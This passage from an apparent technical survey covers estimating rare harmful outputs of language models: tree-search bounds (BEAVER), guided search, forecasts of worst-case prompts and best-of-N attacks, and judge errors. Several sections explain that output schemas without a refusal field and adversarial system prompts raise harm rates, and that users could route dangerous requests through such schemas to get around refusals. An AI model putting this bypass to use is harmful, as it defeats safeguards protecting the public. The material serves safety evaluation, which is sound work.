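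Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues compared three rules for choosing where to cut the text, running each for ten steps on program-writing tasks. Cutting at random reduced masking's divergence from exact conditioning by a factor of 2.1 on average, cutting where the model was most uncertain by 2.4, and rewriting the whole text by 5.1. For rare harm, though, a full rewrite is just another masked draw and discards any progress the chain has made, so a mixture of full rewrites and later cuts is safer.

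In a schema with an "error" field for refusals and a "steps" field for instructions, the field name right after the opening brace determines whether the answer is a refusal. A random cut in a 200-token answer falls early enough to change that field only about 1% of the time. The evaluator can cut there more often if the acceptance rule uses the ratio of cut probabilities instead of the ratio of lengths.

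Twisted sequential Monte Carlo extends each particle with tokens sampled under the mask. To estimate q(H), it multiplies the particle's weight by ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁ at each step. To estimate P(H and C), it also multiplies the weight by the valid mass at each step. *GrammarRL* already runs the untwisted method under a grammar, for tasks such as filling a JSON object with the people and places in a text.

The twist should match the quantity being estimated. In the two-branch example, the chance of harm after the opening brace is 0.001 in free text but 1 under masking. A twist trained on free text would assign a very low chance of harm to the most dangerous branch, and resampling would discard most of the particles on it.

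These constrained versions follow from the general formulas, but none of the studies described here has used one to measure harm. They would be useful mainly when harmful completions stay rare even under the constraint.

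## Computing guaranteed bounds by searching the tree of outputs

The estimators described so far all rely on random draws, so a run can miss one kind of harmful answer and be badly wrong without warning. A program can instead explore the possible completions systematically and add up their exact probabilities. This gives a range that is certain to contain the probability of harm. For long answers the range is often too wide to be useful, but a strict format can narrow it greatly.

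### The tree of possible outputs

The completions of a prompt form a tree. It starts from the empty answer, and each branch adds one possible next token, until the answer reaches the end token or the length limit. Multiplying a partial answer's token probabilities gives the total probability of all the completions that begin with it, so a program can compute a branch's total probability before exploring it.

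Suppose a program has found harmful completions with a total probability of 0.02 and harmless ones with a total of 0.90. The remaining 0.08 belongs to unfinished branches. P(H) is at least 0.02, because further search cannot remove the harmful completions already found. It is at most 0.10, which it would reach if every unfinished branch led only to harmful completions. Unlike a confidence interval, this range cannot miss the true value by chance, provided the judge always gives the same completion the same label.

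The lower bound is valid no matter how little of the tree the program explores. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) used such bounds in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* to measure how likely models are to produce near-copies of their training text. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, beam search gave a lower bound equal to 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 draws, using about as much computation as 20 draws.

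The search works well there because memorised text takes few forms. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 has an average token probability (geometric mean) of at least about 0.87, and can depart from the model's top choice at most nine times. Harmful answers can usually be worded in far more ways, so a search of the same size would probably find a smaller share of them.

### How BEAVER works

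Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that bounds the probability from both sides. It stores the explored part of the tree in a "token trie". The endpoints of that part form the "frontier", which contains judged answers and unresolved branches. The procedure is:

1. Start with the empty answer, which is unresolved and has a probability of 1.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved endpoint.
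3. If it is a complete answer, have the judge label it. If it is a partial answer, run the model on it once (a forward pass) and add every possible next token as a new endpoint.
4. Stop when no unresolved endpoint has a probability above a chosen tolerance, ε, or when the budget runs out.

The paper bounds the probability that an answer is safe. Subtracting from 1 gives the bounds on harm:

harm found so far ≤ P(H) ≤ harm found so far + unresolved probability

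The vocabulary is too large to store every branch, so BEAVER drops the least likely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps the bounds valid. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) instead verifies a bounded version of the model that uses only the most likely tokens at each step, so its results can leave out rare harm altogether.

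Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy model that writes a command in response to a request to list files. The judge labels a command harmful if it deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight forward passes.

| Answer | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | Harmless | 0.30 |
| `ls` | Harmless | 0.18 |
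| `echo ~` | Harmless | 0.10 |
| `rm -rf /home` | Harmful | 0.09 |
| Everything else | Unresolved | 0.33 |

The probability of harm is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. If no later token can undo a violation, BEAVER can also classify partial answers. Here it could immediately label every answer that starts with `rm` or `chmod` as harmful, which would save three forward passes and raise the lower bound to 0.17.

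### Why it expands the most probable branch

To reach a tolerance of ε, a program must resolve every partial or complete answer with a probability above ε. If it expands one partial answer per forward pass, it must expand every partial answer above ε. Extending an answer never raises its probability, so each of these partial answers can be reached through others that are also above ε. A program that always picks the most probable endpoint therefore expands exactly these partial answers and then stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches the tolerance in fewer passes.

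The theorem covers how much computation is needed to reach a tolerance, but not how much is needed to find harm. The program reaches a harmful branch with a probability of one in a million only after processing everything more likely, including a great many wordings of a refusal.

### What the tests showed

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. The judge checked for leaked email addresses, insecure lines of code or toxic text. Every prompt included a system prompt written to provoke violations.

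The team called a prompt risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. A "safe" prompt could therefore produce a violation in one answer out of ten, 100,000 times the rate of one in a million.

BEAVER was compared with a sampling verifier, which draws complete answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Repeated answers use computation without adding to the sum.

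| Task | Longest answer | Risky prompts certified by BEAVER, relative to the sampling verifier | Forward passes used by the sampling verifier, relative to BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked addresses | 16 tokens | About the same | 13 times |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 7.6 times | 4.4 times |

We can learn little about ordinary sampling, which counts repeated answers, from the toxicity result. For Gemma-3-12B, toxic answers had at least 68% of the probability on average. If seven of ten plain draws are toxic, the lower end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 35%, well above the 10% threshold. Ten draws take at most 320 forward passes, whereas BEAVER used 595 on average, so its advantage on prompts like these is that its bounds are guaranteed.

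The bounds for single prompts also help estimate how common risky prompts are in a larger set. The team drew its 300 prompts for each task at random from several thousand combinations of a request and an adversarial system prompt, then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share that BEAVER would certify as risky. For every model, that share was at least 42% for leaked addresses and at least 27% for insecure code. For toxicity, the lower limit of the interval ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

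Only the lower ends of these intervals apply to the true share of risky prompts, because the calculation counts as not risky any prompts still undecided when BEAVER stopped.

### The cost of reaching rarer harm

To see how the required computation grows, Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with a much larger budget and recorded the results at three tolerances. The table gives averages per prompt.

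| Tolerance | Passes, insecure code | Unresolved | Passes, toxicity | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took five to seven times as many passes, but the unresolved probability fell slowly. If both trends continued, a tolerance of one in a million would take roughly 100,000 to 300,000 passes per prompt and still leave a probability of about 0.06 to 0.12 unresolved, so the upper bound would be too high to show that harm is rare.

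Refusals can be hard to certify as safe. In a separate test on toxic requests, BEAVER bounded the answers of two reasoning models after each wrote out its reasoning. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer as safe in 45 of 103 cases for one model and 1 of 301 for the other. The models could word a refusal in many ways, most of them individually less likely than the tolerance.

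Even a very predictable model leaves some probability unresolved. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, calculated the same kind of range for a tiny model that plans manufacturing steps from a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The version with the most training data got every test case right, but about 1.9% of its probability remained unresolved even with the cut-off for each token lowered to one in 10,000. The search found no plans with steps in the wrong order, though Spieker et al. note that the unresolved part could still contain some.

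The guarantee also assumes that the recorded token probabilities are the ones the model uses. Wadhwa and colleagues found that two identical runs classified 3 to 6 of 300 prompts differently, because the serving software returned slightly different probabilities.

### Guiding the search towards harm

Nazeri and colleagues give up the upper bound and steer the search towards harmful answers. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and average the internal activations of the model under test on each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The program then works as follows:

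1. Score each partial answer by how closely its activations match the harmful direction, multiplied by its probability.
2. Expand the partial answer with the highest score, keeping only the K most probable next tokens.
3. If the judge labels a new partial answer harmful, add its probability to the lower bound and stop extending it.
4. When half of the budget is gone, use the rest to finish the most promising partial answers, always adding the most probable next token.

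A misleading direction makes the search less efficient, but the lower bound stays valid because the program adds up only the probabilities of answers it has found. The judge must treat harm as permanent, which rules out any judge that reads a whole answer and can rate it harmless despite a harmful opening.

The team's earlier example shows a weakness of intervals based on counting. At temperature 0.7 there were no harmful draws, so the lower end of the 99% interval was zero. At 1.0 there were four, and the interval jumped. The bound from the tree, by contrast, never falls as the search continues.

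The experiments gave each method 1,000 generated tokens. In the four below, the temperature was 1.0 and the judge searched for listed words.

| Model and subject | Harmful share of plain draws | 95% interval from those draws | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 0% | 0 to 0.052 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4, explosives | 0% | 0 to 0.264 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, robbery | 8.6% | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
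| Llama-3.1-8B, hacking | 10% | 0.027 to 0.235 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the search proved that harmful outputs were possible when plain sampling had found none. The last two rows show how loose the lower bound can be. In the hacking example, the true rate was probably above 2%, more than ten trillion times the bound, so a tiny lower bound is not evidence that harm is rare.

It still caps the amplification factor. If half of the constrained answers to the Llama-3.2-3B prompt were harmful, the factor would be at most about 1.2 million and, based on the upper end of the sampling interval, at least about 10.

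Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using the 10% threshold.

| Task and model | Certified risky by BEAVER | Certified risky by the guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 |

The guided search cannot certify any prompt as safe because it does not compute an upper bound on harm. However, the comparison tested fairly common violations, while Nazeri and colleagues designed the search for very rare ones, so it is unclear which program would find more harm when the probability of a violation is near one in a million.

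### Bounds on harm under exact conditioning

The same bookkeeping gives bounds on P(H | C), the harm rate under exact conditioning. Let h be the total probability of the harmful valid completions found so far, s the total for the harmless valid ones, and m the total for the unresolved branches. The program can discard completions that break the constraint because they do not affect P(H | C).

Suppose the unresolved branches contain harmful valid completions with a total probability of a, and harmless valid ones with a total of b. Then

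P(H | C) = (h + a) / (h + s + a + b)

Together, a and b cannot exceed m. The ratio is lowest when all of m turns out to be valid and harmless (a = 0, b = m), and highest when all of it is valid and harmful (a = m, b = 0). So

h/(h + s + m) ≤ P(H | C) ≤ (h + m)/(h + s + m)

*The use of conflicts in searching Bayesian networks* (Poole, 2013; first presented in 1993) gives this formula for Bayesian networks, which describe how uncertain facts depend on one another. Poole used it to infer which part of a faulty circuit had failed, given the circuit's output. Here the constraint corresponds to the observed output, and harm to the fault.

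With h = 0.0002 and s = 0.0003, the range depends heavily on m.

| Unresolved probability, m | Lower bound on P(H \| C) | Upper bound on P(H \| C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

In free text, an m of 0.01 would be small enough for most purposes, because it would put P(H) within a range of 0.01. Here it is 20 times the probability of all the valid completions found, so the bounds are almost uninformative. Their width depends on the size of m relative to P(C). It equals m/(h + s + m), so a width below 0.1 requires m to be less than a ninth of h + s. As Poole notes, the width does not depend on the event being estimated, so an evaluator can decide when to stop searching before judging any answers.

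Spieker and colleagues report a ratio of this kind, without the bounds, for a model that writes molecules as strings of symbols. Their search found complete strings whose total probability averaged 0.248 over 90 prompts, of which 0.084 belonged to strings describing chemically valid molecules. They conclude that about 66% of the probability of complete strings went to invalid molecules. If all of the other 0.752 was unresolved, the formula guarantees only that the invalid share is between 16% and 92%.

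### Searching only the valid branches

A search of the free-text tree wastes most of its work when valid answers are rare. In the earlier 5,000-fold example, where P(C) was 0.0002, a program with a tolerance of 0.001 would explore refusals and stop before completing any valid answer.

The program can instead apply the grammar at every step, as a masking decoder does. If the schema requires an opening brace, one forward pass discards every refusal that begins with "I", and m drops from 1 to the probability of the brace. All later passes go to branches that may still be valid. This is safe if the grammar rejects a partial answer only when no continuation could be valid. Spieker and colleagues prove that the upper bound can exclude the probability rejected by such a grammar, and Poole likewise prunes branches that contradict the observations.

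The same search can bound q(H), the harm rate under token masking, if the program also stores each branch's masked probability. The lower bound is the total masked probability of the harmful answers found, and the upper bound adds the masked probability of the unresolved branches. The table applies this to the earlier two-branch example, treating the valid endings of each branch as a single answer.

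| Branches explored | m in free text | Bounds on P(H \| C) | Bounds on q(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first token | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Opening brace | 0.1 | 0.0089 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Opening brace and "null" | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.9 |

The brace branch has most of the probability under masking, but little of the probability of valid outputs in free text. Exploring it therefore gives tight bounds on q(H) but loose bounds on P(H | C). An evaluator should expand branches in order of masked probability to bound q(H), and in order of free-text probability to bound P(H | C).

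These bounds for constrained output follow from Poole's formula and the definition of masking, but none of the studies described here computed them for a language model under a format constraint. BEAVER's main results cover only the raw distribution at temperature 1. In an appendix, Wadhwa and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B with other sampling settings. At temperature 0.7 with strong top-p and top-k truncation, fewer answers remained possible, so the average unresolved probability fell from 0.248 to 0.011 for insecure code and from 0.224 to 0.036 for toxicity. A strict grammar might have a similar effect.

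The upper bound could be most useful when a schema separates refusals from other answers. The earlier schema has an "error" field for refusals and a "steps" field for instructions, and under masking the model chose "steps" with a probability of 0.00025. If "error" accepted only a few fixed codes that the judge would never label harmful, a few forward passes would prove that q(H) is at most 0.00025, whatever the model writes under "steps". Plain sampling would need about 12,000 draws, all harmless, to bring its 95% upper limit that low.

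If "error" instead accepts free text, the program again has to resolve refusals in many wordings. Any long text field has this problem, since almost every individual answer has a probability below any practical tolerance. Weighted draws from the masking decoder will then probably give a narrower range for the same computation, but that range isn't guaranteed.

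## From one prompt to a deployed system

A harm rate measured on one prompt applies only to that exact wording. A deployed system receives millions of different prompts, most of them without an output constraint. Its overall risk depends on how harm rates vary between prompts and on how many requests use constrained decoding.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues used xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. Grok-3 refused to rephrase the other four, which concerned biological dangers. They then estimated the harm rate of every version by importance sampling. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion for the original wording and 0.0015 for the paraphrase with the highest rate, which is 300 million times higher. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding estimates were 0.0002 and 0.45.

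The largest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, but plain sampling supports the general result. The team sampled 100 answers to each version of 100 of the requests. With the original wording, 11% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful answer, and with the worst paraphrase 61% did. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A few paraphrases also changed the meaning slightly (one left out the original's explicit mention of violence), so wording alone may not explain every shift.

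The amplification factor also depends on the request's wording, because it cannot exceed 1/P(H). For Qwen2.5-7B, a constraint could multiply the harm rate by up to 5,000 for the original request, but by at most 2.2 for its worst paraphrase.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers can test thousands of prompts before release, and users then send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the harm rates of a small set of prompts to forecast three quantities for a much larger set of n prompts:

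- the highest harm rate of any prompt
- the share of prompts whose harm rate exceeds a threshold
- the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ), where R₁ to Rₙ are the harm rates.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each harm rate R to a score:

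s = −log(−log R)

For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the probability of exceeding a score s is 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(s − μ)/β). When s is large, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the probability is then −(s − μ)/β, which is a straight line in s. The top scores of individual prompts should follow a line of the same kind. The procedure is:

1. Estimate the harm rate of each of m prompts and convert it to a score.
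2. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the i-th highest as the score that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts exceed.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a · s + b, through the ten points.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, set the share to 1/n. The forecast for the worst prompt is s = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a harm rate.

The line means that −log R shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a harm rate of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. We would then be forecasting a prompt that leads to harm in a tenth of its answers, based on 1,000 prompts that all look harmless. But the forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the rate for one prompt in 100 were 10⁻⁶, the forecast for one in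 100,000 would fall from 0.1 to 0.017.

The paper argues that the scores should follow a Gumbel distribution by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computation grows. It does not prove this, so the support for the method comes mostly from its results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 or more. The baseline assumed that the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

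| Forecast | Gumbel line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm rate | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the others must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

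To save computation, these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, instead of using a judge. They therefore ignored every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team drew 100 or 500 answers per prompt and searched them for keywords. Their estimates of the highest rate were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for simply using the highest rate in the evaluation set. But 500 answers per prompt are only enough to measure fairly common harm. For rare harm, Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both suggest using importance sampling to estimate the per-prompt rates.

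Schwarzer and Niekum got worse results with real prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

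They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the top scores affects every model, and with ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high. The true curve may also bend away from the line, in either direction. The evaluation set may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts came from an automated attack. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No method of drawing the line can correct for prompts that are missing from the sample and behave differently from the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its worst prompts fall closer to the line, which cut the squared error in that experiment by a factor of about 60.

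### The chance that some prompt exceeds a threshold

Angell and colleagues skip the line and use the measured harm rates directly. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a harm rate of at most τ. If users' prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, all n of them stay at or below τ with probability F(τ)ⁿ, so

P(worst of n prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a harm rate above 0.01. Then F(0.01) = 0.999, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds 0.01 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. This chance is about 10% for 100 prompts and over 99% for 5,000.

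To test the formula, the team pooled the 7,725 paraphrases, estimated F from a random 30% of them and predicted the worst-case risk for the other 70%. The predictions were close at a range of thresholds. This was an easy test, however, because the team split the data by paraphrase rather than by request. With 25 paraphrases per request, almost every request in the larger group also had paraphrases in the smaller one. The result therefore supports using the formula for new wordings of familiar requests, but provides little evidence that it works for new subjects.

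The formula also fails when no prompt in the evaluation set exceeds the threshold, because F(τ) is then estimated as 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of prompts. By the rule of three, if none of about 2,300 prompts exceeds τ, the true share above τ could still be as high as 0.0013. At that share, 5,400 new prompts would almost certainly include at least one above τ. The straight line of Jones and colleagues still gives an estimate in this case, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

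Users can also send the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, whose parameter α is small when many requests have rates near zero. The forecast from n attempts is then

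success by N = 1 − (1 − success by n) · (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. Across the attacks tested, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The fitted values would change with a different set of requests.

### Random prompts with fixed answers

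In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the related problem of estimating how often a model outputs a chosen token across random prompts. They draw each prompt from a defined distribution, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so only the prompt is random.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimator could use only about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

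Two of their estimators use importance sampling, drawing more of the inputs that are likely to produce the chosen token. The simpler one adjusts each input position separately, using the gradient to identify words that raise the token's logit. The other builds inputs with a Markov chain that replaces one word at a time, so it can find combinations of words that matter only together.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token, so it does not need to find an input that produces it. The better of its two versions splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,000 inputs. Suppose that the token appears only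 when both parts are unusually high, and that each is high once in 10,000 inputs. The sample would contain six or seven examples of each, and about 43 of the artificial combinations would produce the token. This gives an estimate of one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts really are independent.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation overall, and both beat plain sampling. The simpler importance sampler did better on the smaller models, and the Markov chain sampler did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which notes that twisted sequential Monte Carlo might have done better still, but it did not run that comparison. ARC is mainly interested in cases where searching for an example is hopeless. For instance, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, no search could find an input for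 a given output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) continues this research, but its guarantees cover only networks with random, untrained weights.

Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to the same benchmark, using the activations just before the model's output layer. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and the random changes at each level preserve this distribution. The score is the chosen token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the chosen token when the score is above zero, so the levels rise towards zero.

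The best method depended on how errors were scored. Under a score that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, splitting was more accurate than activation extrapolation for all three model sizes. Wu and Hilton's score penalizes underestimates more heavily, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Activation extrapolation did better on that score because it tended to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which gives an infinite penalty under the same score. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by first adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

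Splitting may reach activations that no text could produce. The fitted distribution may also be wrong in the tail, which is the part that matters. All these results concern single tokens from very small models.

None of these methods measures the output distribution of one prompt. If the prompt is fixed and the answer is deterministic, the probability of harm is either 0 or 1. Two systems can both produce one harmful answer per million requests on average. In the first, every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. In the second, one prompt in a million always leads to harm and the rest never do. Greedy decoding removes the harm in the first system, because the most likely answer to every prompt is harmless. Repeated sampling from a typical prompt would find harm only in the first system, and only with enough draws.

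An evaluator can estimate the average over both prompts and completions by applying importance sampling to both. Each draw's weight is the prompt's weight times the completion's weight. If the proposal makes a dangerous prompt 100 times as common as in real traffic and a certain harmful completion 1,000 times as likely, that completion counts as 1/100,000 of a harmful draw. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but do not test the combination.

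### Adding constraints to the forecast

The overall harm rate of a system is a weighted average over its decoding modes:

harm rate of the system = sum over modes of (share of traffic × average harm rate in that mode)

This follows from the rules of probability, but none of the studies described here applies it to constrained decoding. The numbers below are invented.

| Mode | Share of traffic | Harm rate | Harmful answers per billion requests | Share of all harm |
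|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1% | 0.001 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Free text | 99% | 0.0000001 | 99 | 1% |

The constrained 1% of traffic causes about 99% of the expected harm. A developer who tested only free text would expect 100 harmful answers per billion requests, but the system would produce about 10,100. Even if only one request in 1,000 used the constraint, constrained answers would cause about 91% of the harm.

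Measuring each mode separately also takes fewer draws. When every draw uses a new random prompt from the traffic, the earlier formulas for plain sampling apply to the average harm rate. Estimating the overall rate to within 10% would take about ten million draws from mixed traffic, while estimating the constrained rate to the same precision takes about 100,000 constrained draws. If another 300,000 free-text draws produced no harmful completions, that would put the free-text rate below 0.00001, so free text could at most roughly double the total. Importance sampling could tighten this bound.

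Constrained requests use many different schemas. An average harm rate of 0.001 could come from a single schema that doesn't allow refusals, is used in 1% of constrained requests, and leads to harmful completions in 10% of those. A sample of 50 constrained requests would miss that schema 61% of the time. Grouping schemas by whether they allow a refusal, and sampling each group separately, reduces this risk.

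Forecasts of the worst prompt also need to separate constrained requests from free-text ones. Constrained requests can be the kind of rare input that makes a forecast too low in Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis. If 1% of traffic is constrained, a random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of including none. An evaluator can instead estimate F separately for each mode. For a million requests with 1% constrained, the chance that none exceeds τ is the constrained F(τ) to the power 10,000, multiplied by the free-text F(τ) to the power 990,000. BEAVER's certificates need the same separation, since they cover only the set of prompts from which the sample is drawn.

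### When the modes receive different prompts

Dividing the constrained harm rate by the free-text rate gives the amplification factor only if both modes receive the same prompts, which they usually don't. Developers send most constrained requests, often to extract data or sort messages, while free-text requests include everything people type into a chatbot. If only dangerous prompts lead to harm, for example, the ratio also depends on how often each mode receives them.

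| | Free text | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are dangerous | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Harm rate on a dangerous prompt | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Harm rate of the whole mode | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |

The constraint makes harm 1,000 times as likely on the same prompt, but the harm rate of the constrained mode is only ten times that of free text. Comparing harm rates can also overstate the constraint's effect. A company that uses a schema to classify abusive messages sends many prompts with harmful content, so its harm rate could be high even if the schema didn't make harm more likely.

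To isolate the effect of the constraint, the evaluator can rerun the prompts from constrained traffic with the constraint off and everything else unchanged. In the example, the harm rate of those prompts falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, which gives the correct factor of 1,000. Dividing the average rates is better than averaging the factors of individual prompts. If one prompt goes from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ and another from 0.01 to 0.02, the average factor is 501, but the expected harm only doubles.

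Realistic prompts are the hardest part to obtain. OpenAI notes that developers usually build evaluations around particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the results may be a poor guide to rates across all traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed past conversations through a new model before releasing it. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts.

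Agents' tool use was the hardest case to replay, because an agent's behaviour depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation. Tool calls are also a common use of constrained decoding, so replays may be least reliable where the constraint matters most. A replay must also restore the original schema and decoding settings, or the model will generate free text for requests that were originally constrained.

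Outside researchers have to rely on public conversations such as WildChat. OpenAI says these may differ from private traffic because people may not share sensitive chats and because the ways they use AI have changed over the past few years. Chat collections probably also contain few developer requests that include a schema.

Past traffic may also be a poor guide because people can move their dangerous requests to a certain schema if they learn that it gets around refusals. If dangerous prompts in the example above became as common in constrained traffic as in free text, the harm rate of the constrained mode would rise a hundredfold, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, with no change to the model or the schema.

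## Checking an estimate and acting on it

Every estimator depends on a judge, and when harm is rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the harmful answers. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also one harmless answer in 1,000. In a million answers, ten are harmful and the judge flags about 1,010. About 99% of the flagged answers are harmless, and the measured harm rate is about 101 times the true rate.

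False alarms usually make the amplification factor too low, because they inflate a small rate proportionally more than a large one. If half of the constrained answers are harmful and false alarms raise the measured unconstrained rate from 0.00001 to 0.00101, the true factor is 0.5/0.00001 = 50,000, but the measured factor is about 0.5/0.00101, or 495. But a judge that misses 30% of harmful answers in both formats makes both rates 30% too low, which leaves the factor unchanged.

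Real judges can be this unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged, drawn from direct requests and several kinds of jailbreak. Of these, 1,437 were harmful, or about 22% (the paper swaps the two percentages). The judge was the StrongREJECT model that Angell and colleagues used, with effectively the same cut-off. Jailbreaks can distort a model's writing, so the judge may do better on answers to plain requests. Still, a single flagged answer in 10,000 is weak evidence that a request ever produces a harmful answer.

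### One wrong label can dominate a weighted estimate

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and otherwise refuses, and a less safe version does each half the time. A harmful draw from the less safe version has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, while a refusal has a weight of about 2. In 1,000 draws, the weights of the 500 harmful ones add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. If the judge mislabels one refusal as harmful, that refusal counts as much as 10,000 harmful draws, so the total rises to 2.1 and the estimate becomes 21 times too high.

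With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about 39% of such runs contain at least one mislabelled refusal. The other 61% give a good estimate by luck. Importance sampling therefore concentrates the judge's false positives in fewer runs, where they distort the estimate more, rather than removing them.

### Judges that treat formats differently

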